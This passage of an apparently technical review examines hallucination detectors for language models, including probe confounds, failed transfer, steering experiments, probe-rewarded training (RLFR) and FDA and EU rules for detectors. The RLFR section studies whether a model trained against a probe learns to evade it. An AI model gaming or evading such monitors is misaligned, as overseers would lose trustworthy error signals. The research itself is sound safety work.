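A detector using only the task and the writer's identity would score 0.84, as high as the best proxy analyzer. The comparison is approximate because these calculations use all of RAGTruth instead of the test portion, and a real detector would have to infer the writer from the text. Rathmayr and colleagues' probe did almost as well on writers absent from its training data, so the writer's style is unlikely to explain its score, although the task could still contribute.

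Dubanowska and colleagues also held both factors constant by testing linear probes on answers written by one model, Llama-2-7B, for one task at a time. The AUROC was 0.69 for questions, 0.66 for data-to-text and 0.64 for summaries, compared with 0.80 for all three together. Hidden states seem to contain some information about errors in these answers, but much less than the combined score suggests.

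### Detectors that failed on new data

To test whether the detectors worked on another dataset, Dubanowska and colleagues applied them to SQuAD. Llama-2-7B answered SQuAD's questions, and a larger Llama model labelled each answer by comparing it with the reference answers.

| Detector | AUROC on RAGTruth | AUROC on SQuAD |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 0.80 | 0.51 |
| Random forest (many decision trees) | 0.70 | 0.50 |
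| Classifier on sparse autoencoder features | 0.71 | 0.48 |
| SAPLMA | 0.75 | 0.55 |
| ReDeEP | 0.73 | 0.52 |

All five detectors perform close to chance on SQuAD. The naive classifier's success makes this drop less surprising, because SQuAD has only one task and recognising the task no longer helps. When the researchers trained detectors on one RAGTruth task and tested them on another, the results were also mostly near chance. But in that experiment the linear probe scored only 0.56 to 0.60 even on the task it was trained for, so there was little to transfer.

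Hussain and Kantarcioglu found a similar pattern. When they trained DRIFT on one dataset and tested it on another, the AUROC was usually between 0.45 and 0.60. The clearest exception was an AUROC of 0.73 when they trained it on HaluEval and tested it on HaluBench, which consists mostly of HaluEval.

Even a small change in wording can make a detector fail. Dubanowska and colleagues cite earlier work by Levinstein and Herrmann, who found that SAPLMA's accuracy dropped to chance on negated sentences. A probe trained on statements such as "Paris is the capital of France" and "Paris is the capital of Spain" could separate them by truth or by whether the two names belong together. Both rules fit training data without negations, so the probe may learn either one. The statement "Paris is not the capital of Spain" distinguishes the rules, because it is true even though the names do not belong together.

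Adding negations doesn't automatically solve the problem. Contrast-Consistent Search, a method that needs no labels, looks for a direction along which a statement and its negation get opposite values. Truth has this property, but so does the presence of the word "not". Levinstein and Herrmann found that the method detected negation rather than truth.

### Why some probes transferred

Several probes described earlier did work on new data. SAPLMA transferred to new topics, O'Neill and colleagues' probe worked on a second set of news summaries, and Obeso and colleagues' probes worked on trivia and mathematics.

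*RAGognizer* (2026) fine-tunes a language model together with a detector that scores each token. The resulting system had the highest average AUROC on four sets of questions, two of which, HaluEval and HDM-Bench, provide no training data. The LoRA version of Obeso and colleagues' probe also did well and sometimes beat *RAGognizer*. Since both methods change the model's weights, their success is weak evidence about the original hidden states. A general tendency to suspect longer answers could also raise a detector's score, even on an unfamiliar dataset such as HaluEval.

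Detectors transferred successfully in SAPLMA's tests and in the two sets of news summaries, where the topic or the source changed but the task and the way of producing errors did not. In the transfers that failed, Dubanowska and colleagues changed the dataset, the source of the labels and the mixture of tasks all at once.

The training data differ too. Obeso and colleagues trained on answers about many subjects, with each entity labelled separately. Recognising the subject would not help much there, because one answer can contain both true and false names. In RAGTruth, however, recognising the task lowers the training loss immediately. This suggests that varied data and precise labels make it harder for a probe to rely on a shortcut. To test this fairly, researchers could train the same probe on equal numbers of answers from one dataset and from many, then compare the results on a new dataset.

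### Associations that the model itself has learned

A detector can also fail when its test data is sound, because of a misleading pattern in the text that the language model learned from. *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2025) studies such a pattern using 20,000 invented people with six attributes each, such as a birthplace and an employer. The researchers trained small GPT-2-style models on descriptions of half of these people. With probability $\rho$, which sets the strength of the pattern, a person has the attribute linked to their surname, and otherwise the attribute is random.

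If there are $m$ possible cities, the probability that someone with a given surname comes from the linked city is

$$\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{m}$$

With 100 cities, this is 0.01 when $\rho$ = 0 and about 0.90 when $\rho$ = 0.9. An ideal guess about an unfamiliar person would have the same confidence. Suppose a model has memorised the birthplace of everyone in its training data and gives each one a probability of nearly 1. As the link gets stronger, the confidence of an ideal guess gets closer to that of a memory.

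Wang and colleagues tested this with questions about the birthplaces of 2,000 people from the training data and of invented people who differed from them only in their middle names. They tried four detectors based on output probabilities or attention, along with linear probes on the hidden states. All did worse as $\rho$ increased, and most performed poorly at $\rho = 0.9$. The same happened with SmolLM2, an existing 1.7-billion-parameter model, after further training on the invented people.

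Training the models to refuse questions about unknown people also became less effective as $\rho$ rose, and larger models were no more resistant. One limitation is that the test counts every answer about an invented person as a hallucination, even though at $\rho$ = 0.9 the linked city is a sensible guess for someone with that surname. The test therefore measures only whether the detector can recognise that the model has never encountered the person.

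The researchers also proved, for a simplified regression model, that a model that generalises well will be confident about new cases that fit a learned pattern. A model that memorises every example separately can recognise when a case is new, but only because it has learned nothing general. The proof concerns detectors based on confidence, so it doesn't rule out a probe that finds some other sign of missing knowledge.

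For real questions, Wang and colleagues used SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, and measured how often the names in a question and the names in the model's answer appear in the same Wikipedia articles. In one example, a model had to say which academic society the computer scientist Sarita Adve was elected to in 2020. It answered the Association for Computing Machinery, which is much more closely associated with the term "computer scientist" than the correct answer, the American Academy of Arts and Sciences.

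When these associations were strongest, most detectors were barely better than guessing on GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-30B. The researchers did not control the associations here, so the questions may differ in other ways that affect detection. Still, the result fits the experiment with invented people. It also resembles the case where Claude 3.5 Haiku made up an answer instead of refusing because Karpathy's name was familiar.

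### Controls for a sound study

Five controls would separate most of these explanations.

| Control | What researchers do | What it rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Text-only baseline | Train a simple classifier on the words that the probed model sees | Wording, topic or format alone explains the score |
| Shuffled labels | Give the training texts random labels and repeat the whole procedure | The procedure finds patterns in noise |
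| Length control | Compare right and wrong answers of similar length | The detector mainly measures length |
| New domain | Test the detector on another subject without retraining it | The detector depends on the topics or habits of one dataset |
| The model's own answers | Have the probed model write the answers, then label them | The detector recognises text by a different author |

The text-only baseline must not use the reference answer, and it should be too simple to check facts. A classifier trained on word counts is suitable, but a fine-tuned language model may succeed by recognising the errors. If the word-count classifier scores 0.90 and a probe scores 0.92, the probe adds little. On a dataset like RAGTruth, the baseline should also take as inputs the task and which model wrote the response.

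Shuffling the labels is a useful check only if it is done before training. Hussain and Kantarcioglu shuffled the test labels after training, which gives any detector an average AUROC of 0.5. Repeating the training and testing with random training labels also shows how much picking the best layer on the test data raises the score. With 40 right and 40 wrong test answers, a useless probe's AUROC typically varies by about 0.065 around 0.5. If a model had 32 layers with independent results, the best layer's AUROC would average about 0.63 by chance.

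Niu and colleagues found that longer answers tend to contain more hallucinated passages, so a detector that uses length is not necessarily wrong. Comparing answers of similar length shows what the detector adds beyond length. When researchers test a detector in a new domain, they should at first keep the task and the definition of an error the same, or they will not know which change caused a failure.

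Detectors usually score lower on the model's own answers. In *SIRIN*, the probe on Qwen3-4B had an AUROC of 0.75 for hallucinations in the model's own answers to SQuAD questions. Such tests still need the other controls, since a model may write longer or vaguer answers when it is wrong. A stricter test, which Yuan and colleagues used for mathematics, samples several answers to each question and compares right answers only with wrong answers to the same question. The answers being compared then have the same writer, task and question difficulty.

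## Can errors be corrected by acting on the internal signal?

A detector can pass all five controls and still not help correct the errors it finds. Researchers have tried to correct errors by changing a model's hidden states while it runs, or by using the error signal to train it. Changing hidden states has sometimes worked well. Bertolazzi and colleagues repaired a model's checking of sums by moving a late hidden state to an early layer, and Aghzal and colleagues steered a web agent away from most of the page elements it would have invented. In both cases the right answer was already available, in a later layer or in the prompt. Attempts to correct medical and factual errors have had weaker results.

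### Missed hazards in patient messages

In *Interpretability without actionability*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) studied medical triage, where a model reads a patient's message and has to say whether it describes something that needs action, such as a drug interaction or an overdose. Of the 400 messages, 144 contained a hazard. Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct flagged 65 of these (45%) and raised false alarms on 40 of the 256 harmless messages. Yet a linear probe on its hidden states, averaged over the input, separated hazardous from harmless messages with an AUROC of 0.982. Basu and colleagues call this difference a "knowledge-action gap" and tried to close it with four methods.

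- **Concept steering** used a different model, Steerling-8B, whose designers route its computation through 33,732 named concepts that a user can set by hand. The researchers changed the 20 concepts most associated with each type of hazard.
- For **sparse autoencoder steering**, they trained an autoencoder on layer 14 of Qwen and fixed 20 hazard features at their average level in messages where Qwen had detected the hazard.
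- What they call **activation patching** adds a direction to the hidden state at layer 22. The direction is the average state for detected hazards minus the average for missed ones.
- The **truthfulness separator vector** is the same difference at layer 23. Despite its name, it separates detected hazards from missed ones, not true statements from false ones.

| Method | Setting | Misses fixed | Correct detections broken |
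|---|---|---|---|
| Concept steering | Hazard concepts set to 0 | 17 of 85 | 25 of 47 |
| | Random concepts set to 0 | 26 of 85 | 29 of 47 |
| Autoencoder features | Hazard features | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 |
| | Random features | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 |
| Activation patching | Strength 1 | 6 of 79 | 6 of 65 |
| | Strength 5 | 16 of 79 | 5 of 65 |
| Separator vector | Strength 1 | 5 of 79 | 5 of 65 |
| | Strength 10 | 19 of 79 | 4 of 65 |
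| Random direction | Strength 1 | 7 of 79 | 7 of 65 |
| | Strength 5 | 3 of 79 | 9 of 65 |

At best, steering fixed 19 misses and broke 4 detections, which would raise the share of hazards detected from 45% to 56%. A random direction did more harm than good at strength 5, so the separator vector probably has some specific effect, although Basu and colleagues ran no random control at strength 10. They report the effects of steering only on hazardous messages, so we can't tell whether it improved detection or just lowered the threshold for flagging a hazard. A model that answered "call your doctor" to every message would fix all 79 misses and break nothing. They also computed the separator vector from the same 144 hazards they tested it on, which may inflate the result.

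Concept steering worked best when researchers switched off the hazard concepts, although this should make a model miss more hazards. Switching off random concepts had a similar effect, so the changes probably came from disturbing the model in general.

The autoencoder result is weak evidence about autoencoders in general. Basu and colleagues trained theirs on 62,662 tokens, fewer than four for each of its 16,384 features. It was also not very sparse. An average of 1,455 features (about 9%) were active per token, compared with at most 0.1% in Zhao and colleagues' transcoders. The exact zeros are also suspicious, because the method replaces the hidden state with the autoencoder's imperfect reconstruction, which should have changed at least a few answers whichever features the researchers chose. Basu and colleagues suggest that later layers compensated for the edit, but it seems at least as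 likely that the edit never took effect.

### Does the model know about the hazard?

The probe's high score has another possible explanation. A physician wrote half of the 400 messages for the study, and the other half are real messages from patients on Medicaid, the US public health insurance for people with low incomes. The physician wrote 132 of the 144 hazardous messages but only 68 of the 256 harmless ones. A probe that recognised nothing but the source would therefore flag 91.7% of the hazards and 26.6% of the harmless messages. With ties counting as half,

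$$\text{AUROC} = \frac{0.917 + (1 - 0.266)}{2} = 0.83$$

Basu and colleagues do not control for this. They trained and tested the probe on both sources together and give no separate score for either.

However, the source of the messages cannot explain the whole score. Pairing each hazardous message with each harmless one gives 144 × 256 = 36,864 pairs, and an AUROC of 0.982 means that the probe orders about 660 of them incorrectly. The physician wrote both messages in 132 × 68 = 8,976 pairs. Even if all 660 mistakes were in those pairs, the probe would still order 93% of those pairs correctly.

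It is more doubtful that the signal captures anything beyond the words of the message. The probe already scored 0.96 at layer 0, where the model has done little or no processing, and all the later layers together added only 0.02. An average over tokens at layer 0 mostly records which words occur, and words like "overdose" may be enough to identify many of the hazards. Without a comparison to a classifier trained on word counts, the probe is good evidence that the messages contain enough information to identify the hazards, but much weaker evidence that the model has recognised them and failed to act.

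The model also detected more hazards than the 45% figure suggests. Basu and colleagues counted a hazard as detected if the answer contained a phrase from a fixed list, such as "call your doctor". The list missed third-person advice such as "contact the patient's healthcare provider", which is a natural reply because the prompt says the message comes from a care coordinator. Scored with a better list, the model detected 73% of the hazards. About half of the 79 "misses" therefore seem to have been warnings in other words, and steering may have "fixed" some of them by changing only the phrasing.

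Even with the better list, the model still missed 39 hazards. The probe missed at most 15, because it misclassified 15 of the 400 messages at its default threshold. Basu and colleagues suggest using the probe to choose which messages to send to a human reviewer, which doesn't require the model to change its answer.

### Steering features for unknown names

Ferrando and colleagues found features for known and unknown names in Gemma 2, which are natural candidates for steering to correct factual errors. They had to push these features very hard to change the model's behaviour. *Does the Model Use the Feature?* (Che and Li, 2026) tested whether the features also have an effect at the levels they reach in ordinary text.

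Che and Li first repeated the original experiment on the smaller Gemma 2 model. Strong steering with the unknown-name feature made the model decline 79% of questions about unknown names, up from 33%. They then changed the feature only at the last token of the name. Setting it near the top of its normal range raised the refusal rate by 1.5 percentage points, which could easily be chance. Setting it far above that range, to the level strong steering reaches, raised the rate by 12 points.

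In another test, they matched questions about known and unknown names and swapped the feature's value between them. The share of the natural difference that a swap transfers is

$$\rho = \frac{\text{refusal rate after the swap} - \text{refusal rate before}}{\text{refusal rate for unknown names} - \text{refusal rate for known names}}$$

Setting the unknown-name feature on known names to its value on unknown names transferred about 3 of the 27.7 points (12%). The reverse swap removed 7%. Neither result was clearly different from zero.

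This is compatible with Ferrando and colleagues' finding that refusals fell sharply when they removed the unknown-name direction from the model's weights. Removing a direction from the weights affects every layer and token, whereas Che and Li edited a single place. Che and Li also tested a different direction, one for refusing instructions. Removing it in one place lowered refusals by 5 to 6 points, while removing it everywhere lowered them by 45. The model may therefore use the unknown-name direction in several places, so changing it in one has little effect.

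Che and Li also measured how accuracy depends on the name a question uses. For example, Gemma answers questions about a video game better when they call it "Battlefield Play4Free" than when they use the abbreviation "BFP4F". Across 500 such pairs, using the common name raised accuracy by 11.2 points. Copying the whole hidden state from the common name to the rare one raised it by 10.6 points, but copying only the value of the known-name feature had no effect (−0.2 points). So the hidden state for the common name contains the information the model needs to answer correctly, while the feature at most indicates that this information is present.

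Vicentino's *Hallucination-Induction, Not Calibration* repeated the search for such features in a newer and larger model, Qwen3.6-27B. The best single feature separated known from unknown names with an AUROC of 0.814. Steering it alone had no effect on refusal calibration, meaning how well the model's refusals match the gaps in its knowledge. Switching off 200 features at once had a much larger effect than switching off 200 random ones, but it made the model invent more. When Vicentino had Claude check the answers for known names, wrong answers had risen from 62% to 77% and correct ones had fallen from 8% to zero. Before that check, the result had looked like success.

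A direction that detects unknown names may also differ from the one that makes a model refuse. *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (2026) found a direction that separated real from invented names perfectly, but steering along it barely changed behaviour. Its cosine with the refusal direction was between 0.12 and 0.20 in four models. If both directions have length 1 and their cosine is 0.15, pushing the hidden state by 10 along the detection direction moves it by only 1.5 along the refusal direction. Turning the detection direction 15 degrees towards the refusal direction raises this to 4. In the experiment, this 15-degree turn increased refusals from 13% to 60%, though according to the paper, the cosine alone does not predict how well a direction will steer.

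Good control over refusals does not guarantee better calibration. In *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models*, Brzezinka (2026) steered Gemma-4-12B with a familiarity direction while it answered questions about Polish names. Steering one way raised refusals for well-known names from 24% to 100%, which stops the model from answering questions it could answer. Steering the other way cut refusals for unknown names from 73% to zero, which makes the model answer questions it can't. Using a probe to decide whether the model should answer each question is more promising. Brzezinka found this competitive with other methods that act before the model answers, although detectors that read the finished answer predicted errors better on average.

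Some of these refusals may also be superficial. Kazei used several methods to make Qwen3-1.7B open with a refusal, and steering a single autoencoder feature led to full refusals no more often than the other methods did.

Similar doubts apply more generally to features that predict errors. *From Error Prediction to Causal Influence* (2026) tested such features on multiple-choice questions. Their effect grew steadily with steering strength in 51.8% of cases, compared with 46.6% for random features.

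### Is a hallucination harder to undo than to cause?

Steering might fail because a model commits to a false answer early. *Hallucination as Trajectory Commitment* (Akarlar, 2026) studied this by sampling 20 completions from Qwen2.5-1.5B for each of 61 prompts. For 27 prompts, the model produced at least two correct and at least two hallucinated completions. For instance, it continued "The capital of Myanmar is a city called" with the correct answer, Naypyidaw, three times and with Yangon 17 times.

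Akarlar used eight of these prompts to copy hidden states between correct and hallucinated completions, one layer at a time, just after the first generated token. Copying from a correct completion into a hallucinated one worked best at layer 24, where it corrected the hallucination in 33% of trials. Copying in the other direction had the most effect at layer 20, where it corrupted the correct completion in 88% of trials. Averaged over all 28 layers, the correction rate was 16% and the corruption rate was 69%. Akarlar concludes that a hallucination is a stable state that a model enters easily and leaves with difficulty.

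A simpler explanation for the asymmetry may be that correct completions often go wrong even without a patch. Sampling these prompts again without patching gave a correct answer 10% of the time, which is the baseline for correction, but Akarlar reports no baseline for corruption. That baseline could be high, since the model hallucinated in 55% of ordinary completions (20 for each of the 27 prompts) and was correct in only 32%. A fair test would let correct completions continue from the same point without a patch and count how many go wrong.

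The samples were also small, with 24 trials per condition. Akarlar measured the correction rate at layer 20 and the first step in three separate experiments and got 13%, 21% and 29%. Given this variation, the rise from 13% to 33% when the patch covered four steps instead of one is weak evidence that longer patches work better. The 33% is also the highest result from 28 layers, so it is probably somewhat inflated.

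In preliminary tests on the same model, Akarlar tried ordinary steering with a direction that predicted hallucination with about 80% accuracy, but this did not prevent hallucination. After Akarlar removed the direction from the hidden state, the signal reappeared in later layers within two or three steps. This fits the idea of a stable state, but it would also happen if the direction only reflected the hallucination and did not help cause it.

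Akarlar also trained a probe on the prompt alone, and its predictions correlated at 0.78 with how often the model hallucinated on each prompt. Among prompts of the same kind, such as those about invented people and places, the correlation mostly disappeared, so the probe seems mainly to have detected the kind of prompt.

### Using probes to train the model

In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) used probes to train a model rather than steer it. Their method, from the interpretability company Goodfire, is called reinforcement learning from feature rewards (RLFR). Reinforcement learning samples many outputs from a model, scores them, and makes outputs like the high-scoring ones more likely. Scoring factual claims is normally expensive because somebody has to look them up. The team estimates that scoring the first 300 training steps using Gemini 2.5 Pro with web search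 would have cost about $344,000, compared with $3,800 using the probes.

The pipeline has five stages.

1. **Labelling.** Gemma-3-12B-IT wrote about 77,000 long answers on subjects such as medicine, law and history. Gemini extracted nearly five million checkable claims, looked them up on the web, and labelled 23% as unsupported.
2. **Detection.** One probe finds where each claim begins and ends, and another estimates the probability that it is false. The system flags a claim if this is at least 0.7.
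3. **Revision.** A separate prompt asks Gemma to keep, correct or retract the flagged claim.
4. **Reward.** Two more probes estimate whether a correction or retraction succeeds. They read the hidden states of a frozen copy of the original Gemma as it processes the revision. The frozen copy also checks that the revision is readable and specific.
5. **Training.** Over 360 updates, Gemma learns to write revisions that earn higher rewards.

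The detection probes keep running when the trained model answers a new question. For each claim they flag, the model writes 32 revisions, each of which keeps, corrects or retracts the claim. The system finds the most common of these three actions and picks the revision of that type with the highest probe score. It inserts any correction or retraction into the answer, and the model continues from there.

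### How much of the gain comes from training?

Prasad and colleagues report that the complete system reduces hallucinations by 58%. The table breaks this down using averages from three runs.

| System | False claims per answer | Further reduction, as a share of 17.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Original Gemma | 17.5 | – |
| Trained Gemma without inserted revisions | 15.8 | 10% |
| Trained Gemma with inserted revisions | 9.6 | 35% |
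| The same, not counting false claims that it corrected or retracted | 7.4 | 13% |

Without the probes at run time, a user would get only the 10% reduction. But training also makes the run-time system more effective. With the same detection probes and one revision per flagged claim, hallucinations fell by 31% for the original Gemma and by about 57% for the trained one. Choosing among 32 revisions added about one more percentage point. Ordinary fine-tuning on the labelled revisions gave a 39% reduction in a single run.

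The largest part of the gain, 35%, comes from the text that follows a revision. Once an answer contains a correction, the model may become more cautious or avoid building on the error. It also makes fewer claims, about 59 per answer instead of 63, perhaps partly because the revisions use up some of the length limit. Goodfire's summary of the work, *Features as Rewards*, reports that inserting revisions has much of this effect even without training: the reduction was 24.9% for the original Gemma.

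Very little of the 58% improvement comes from replacing false claims with true ones. Most comes from the model making fewer false claims or withdrawing them, which is still valuable to a reader. In the complete system, the probes catch 56% of the false claims. The model replaces 22% of those with the right fact (about 1.2 per answer), retracts 36%, and leaves 42% unresolved.

Training also made the model almost always defer to the probes. When the probes flagged a correct claim by mistake, the original Gemma kept it in more than a third of cases. The trained model almost never did, probably because the reward gave it no credit for keeping a claim. About 85% of the flags are right, so deferring helps on average, and the 58% figure already accounts for the correct claims lost this way. If the probes worked badly on a subject, though, the model would withdraw true statements.

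In about 3% of answers, the revisions derailed the text. Asked about the US Supreme Court case *Silverthorne Lumber Co. v. United States*, the model first corrected a detail and later retracted its whole account, writing that it had never heard of the case. It then kept describing the case and retracting what it had written.

*Hallucination Reduction with CASAL*, by Yang, Qiu and colleagues, aims to avoid intervention at run time. The method trains the effect of steering into the model's weights, so that the model answers questions it knows the answers to and abstains from others.

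### Does the probe still work after training?

A model trained against a detector may learn to evade it instead of improving. Prasad and colleagues found little sign of this. Before training, the detection probes caught 62% of Gemma's false claims, with 1.2 false alarms per answer. Afterwards they caught 61%, with 1.3 false alarms. (The figure of 56% above is for answers with inserted revisions.)

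The reward probes, which the training did optimise against, also still worked after training. The team used them to choose among the trained model's revisions, applying them to hidden states from either the frozen original model or the trained model. In both cases, the chosen revisions resolved about 55% of the flagged false claims.

According to Goodfire, the frozen copy is an important reason for this. The trained model can raise its reward only by writing different text, because changing its own hidden states doesn't affect the probes' scores. The model also learned more than how to write false revisions that score well. Gemini, which checked the revisions on the web, judged that a single revision resolved 17% of the flagged false claims before training and 52% after it.

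The probes also contain information that Gemma doesn't use when it judges its own work. Prasad and colleagues had the original model write 256 revisions of each flagged claim. The revisions picked by the reward probes resolved 34% of the flagged false claims, compared with 22% when Gemma graded the revisions itself. Both methods chose from the same revisions, so this is better evidence than the triage study that an internal signal can help correct errors.

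The evidence has two weaknesses. Gemini both labelled the training data and graded the results, so a mistake it makes consistently would look like success, although the team checked some labels by hand. The test questions came from the same collection as the training questions, so the experiment does not show how well the system would work on unfamiliar kinds of text. Prasad and colleagues also warn that longer training might still teach a model to evade the probes.

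## What do regulators of medicine and finance require of an error detector?

People can use a probe to decide which of a model's answers to check even if the probe cannot correct the model, as Basu and colleagues suggested for patient messages. Hospitals and banks that want to use a detector this way must follow rules that regulators wrote mostly with other software in mind. Such rules could require an explanation of the detector's output, evidence of its performance, or knowledge of its internal mechanism. Suppose a detector flags "50 mg" in a discharge summary. The explanation might be that the prescription is for 5 mg. The evidence would include the share of wrong doses that the detector catches and the share of correct ones that it flags. Knowledge of the mechanism would be an account of what in the detector's hidden states separates wrong doses from right ones.

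Regulators ask for some of the first, much of the second and very little of the third. The table lists the main regulatory texts and their status in December 2026.

| Text | Status | When it matters for a detector |
|---|---|---|
| US guidance on clinical decision support | Final, January 2026 | It helps determine whether the detector is a medical device |
| US guidance on AI-enabled device software | Draft since January 2025 | The detector is a device or part of one |
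| US paper on generative AI devices | Discussion only, August 2026 | It imposes no requirements yet |
| EU AI Act, rules for high-risk systems | Law, applying from December 2027 or August 2028 | The detector is a high-risk system or part of one |
| EU Annex 22 on AI in medicine manufacturing | Published as a draft in July 2025, not binding in that form | The detector affects a critical step in production |
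| US guidance on model risk in banks | Final, April 2026 | The detector is neither generative nor agentic |

### When a detector becomes a medical device

US law exempts some software that advises health professionals from regulation as a medical device. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) is the Food and Drug Administration's final guidance on this exemption. It replaced a version from 2022, as Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) explains. The guidance itself is not binding, but the four conditions it interprets are part of the statute:

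1. The software does not analyse medical images or signals, such as a heart trace.
2. It works with medical information, such as a laboratory result or the text of a radiology report.
3. It supports a health professional's decision without replacing or directing their judgement.
4. The professional can independently review the basis for a recommendation, and so does not have to rely primarily on the software.

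Small differences in design can therefore change a detector's legal status. The next table applies the four conditions to hypothetical versions of an error detector for radiology reports.

| What the detector does | Probable status |
|---|---|
| Points out that the findings mention the left lung but the conclusion mentions the right | Exempt |
| Compares the report with the scan | Device, because it analyses an image |
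| Warns doctors about an error while they are treating a stroke | Device, because they have no time to review the basis |
| Points out errors to the patient | Device, because the user is not a health professional |
| Gives the report an error score of 0.83 and nothing else | Device, because the radiologist cannot review the basis |

The fourth condition is the closest that US medical rules come to requiring an explanation. The FDA (2026) recommends that developers describe in plain language how the software works, what data they used and how the software performed in clinical studies. The output should also include relevant facts about the patient and identify missing data. A summary of the general method is enough (the FDA's example is "AI/ML techniques"), so developers don't have to explain what a network has learned.

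However, the recommendation should rest on "information whose meaning could be expected to be independently understood" by the professional. A hidden state's position along some direction is not such information. In one of the FDA's examples, software trained on 100,000 cases from ten clinical sites suggests follow-up after a mammogram. The FDA would treat it as a device because doctors can't see which inputs it uses, whether the data represent their patients, or "the key variables that influenced the recommendations". A probe that reports only a score has the same problem. Yamada and Arase's detector comes closer to meeting this condition because it shows which part of the source a flagged word should match.

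A detector that fails the fourth condition is a device, and the FDA normally expects its developer to show that it is safe and effective. Because a good explanation helps a product avoid this review, a detector that gives clear reasons but misses most errors could reach hospitals without the FDA checking its accuracy, while a more accurate detector that gives no reasons would need review.

### Evidence for detectors that are devices

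In January 2025, the FDA announced draft guidance on what developers of AI devices should submit, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025). *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reports that the agency aims to finalise it in the fiscal year ending September 2027. According to Hogan Lovells' *AI as health care*, the FDA expects developers to describe the model's architecture openly, test it on representative populations and monitor its performance after release. For a probe, the description would cover which language model and layer it reads and how it turns a hidden state into a score, all of which a developer can report without knowing why the score tracks errors.

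Model updates are a particular problem for probes, because a probe is fitted to one version of one language model. Rathmayr and colleagues found that even a change in numerical precision can make a probe less accurate. *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) describes final guidance from August 2025 that could help. Developers can submit a plan for future changes, and if the FDA authorises it, they don't need a new application for each change it covers. A plan for a probe might specify how the developer will refit it after an update and how many errors the refitted probe must catch before release.

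The language model that a detector checks may also be a medical device. In August 2026 the FDA requested comments on its *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, which "does not represent draft or final guidance". RAPS's *GenAI* reports that the agency received more than 500 comments. Draft guidance on generative AI is among the FDA's priorities for fiscal 2027, according to Taylor.

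*Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) proposes grading risk on two scales: how independently the software acts, from giving information to acting with no supervision, and how much harm a wrong output could do. Testing would begin with benchmarks, then move to more realistic clinical settings where necessary.

Several details of the paper, as Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) describes them, bear on error detectors:

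- The FDA would evaluate the finished product, "not the foundation model standing alone". If a device includes a detector, the test would cover the model and the detector together.
- One of ten proposed areas for benchmarks is calibration and uncertainty. False confidence about contested or outdated information would count as a safety failure.
- Sending too many patients for urgent care would count as a failure, as would sending too few. A detector could not pass by flagging everything.
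- The FDA asks whether "machine-based supervisory agents" could do some of the monitoring after release, which is a natural job for an error detector.

The paper also raises the possibility of accepting more uncertainty before release in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Lenz points out that the FDA has been reluctant to make this trade in practice. If the FDA made it for generative AI, patients' safety would depend more on the monitoring. The people who decide whether the product should stay on the market would then also be unaware of any error the detector missed.

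### High-risk systems under the EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act imposes its strictest duties, short of outright bans, on "high-risk" systems. These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation postponed them when it took effect on 27 July 2026. Stand-alone systems, including those that assess people's credit, now have until 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review. The date for AI embedded in regulated products is 2 August 2028, according to Leaseurope, a trade association for leasing companies. Those products include medical devices, according to FinTech Global's *Brussels delays high-risk AI rules, not the rulebook itself*.

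The duties for medical devices could still change. The European Commission can limit how far the Act applies where product law already has similar requirements for AI, according to SCL's *Council of the EU approves AI Omnibus reforms*.

Under the EU AI Act, a medical AI system is high-risk if it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, and an independent body must assess the device. Software that informs diagnosis or treatment generally needs this assessment. The Act also lists systems for triaging emergency patients as high-risk. In finance, it lists systems that assess individuals' creditworthiness but excludes those that detect fraud. A detector that checks a bank chatbot's answers about account fees would therefore probably not be high-risk, while one built into a credit-scoring system probably would be, as part of that system.

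Some detectors could qualify for an exemption. A system on the Act's list is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk and is meant, for example, "to improve the result of a previously completed human activity". This might cover a detector that looks for contradictions in a loan officer's finished report. Systems that profile people cannot use the exemption, and judging whether an applicant's stated income is believable might count as profiling.

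The duties most relevant to an error detector are in Articles 13 to 15. Under Article 13, a high-risk system must be "sufficiently transparent to enable deployers to interpret a system's output". Deployers are the organisations that use the system, such as hospitals and banks. The developer must give them instructions that cover its accuracy, its known risks and, "where applicable", its ability to provide "information that is relevant to explain its output". These last two phrases do not create a general duty to explain every output. A detector's developer would have to tell a hospital what a score of 0.83 means and how often such scores are wrong, but it is unclear what else the developer would have to explain.

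Article 14 requires developers to design the system so that people can oversee it. Those people must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output correctly, override it and stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's suggestions. Interpretability serves only as an aid, since overseers should take into account "the interpretation tools and methods available". Article 15 requires "an appropriate level of accuracy" and robustness throughout the system's life. The Act sets no minimum score, but developers must declare the accuracy and the metrics they used. A detector that does little better than chance on new data, like those that Dubanowska and colleagues tested, would be hard to defend as robust.

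Developers must also document the system's "general logic" and main design choices. As with the FDA's draft, this requirement concerns what the developers built, and these articles do not require them to identify the features or circuits the model learned.

Article 86 comes closer to a right to explanation, but it gives that right to the people affected by a decision. If a bank refuses someone a loan based on a high-risk system's output, that person can ask what role the system played and what "the main elements of the decision" were. The bank could presumably answer that a detector had found two different incomes in the application, without knowing how the detector works internally.

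### AI in medicine factories

Of these texts, the EU's draft Annex 22 would require the most insight into how a model decides. The European Commission published it in July 2025 as an addition to the good manufacturing practice (GMP) rules for medicines, and took comments until October 2025. It covers critical uses of AI, meaning those that directly affect patient safety, product quality or data integrity.

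For critical uses, the draft allows only static models, which do not keep learning, and requires them to give the same output for the same input. Generative AI and large language models "should not be used in critical GMP applications". In non-critical uses, trained staff must take responsibility for checking that the output is suitable.

The draft would therefore keep many of the detectors in earlier sections out of critical uses. The exclusion directly covers a fine-tuned language model that quotes errors, and semantic entropy depends on a language model giving varied answers. It is less clear whether the exclusion covers a linear probe. The probe always gives the same score to the same hidden state and does not generate text, but it needs a language model to supply that state, so a cautious manufacturer would assume that the exclusion applies.

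For the models the draft does allow, manufacturers should record which features of the test data contributed to each decision, such as the rejection of a vial. The draft mentions heat maps and two methods of feature attribution, SHAP and LIME. Before approving the test results, staff should check whether the model relied on appropriate features.

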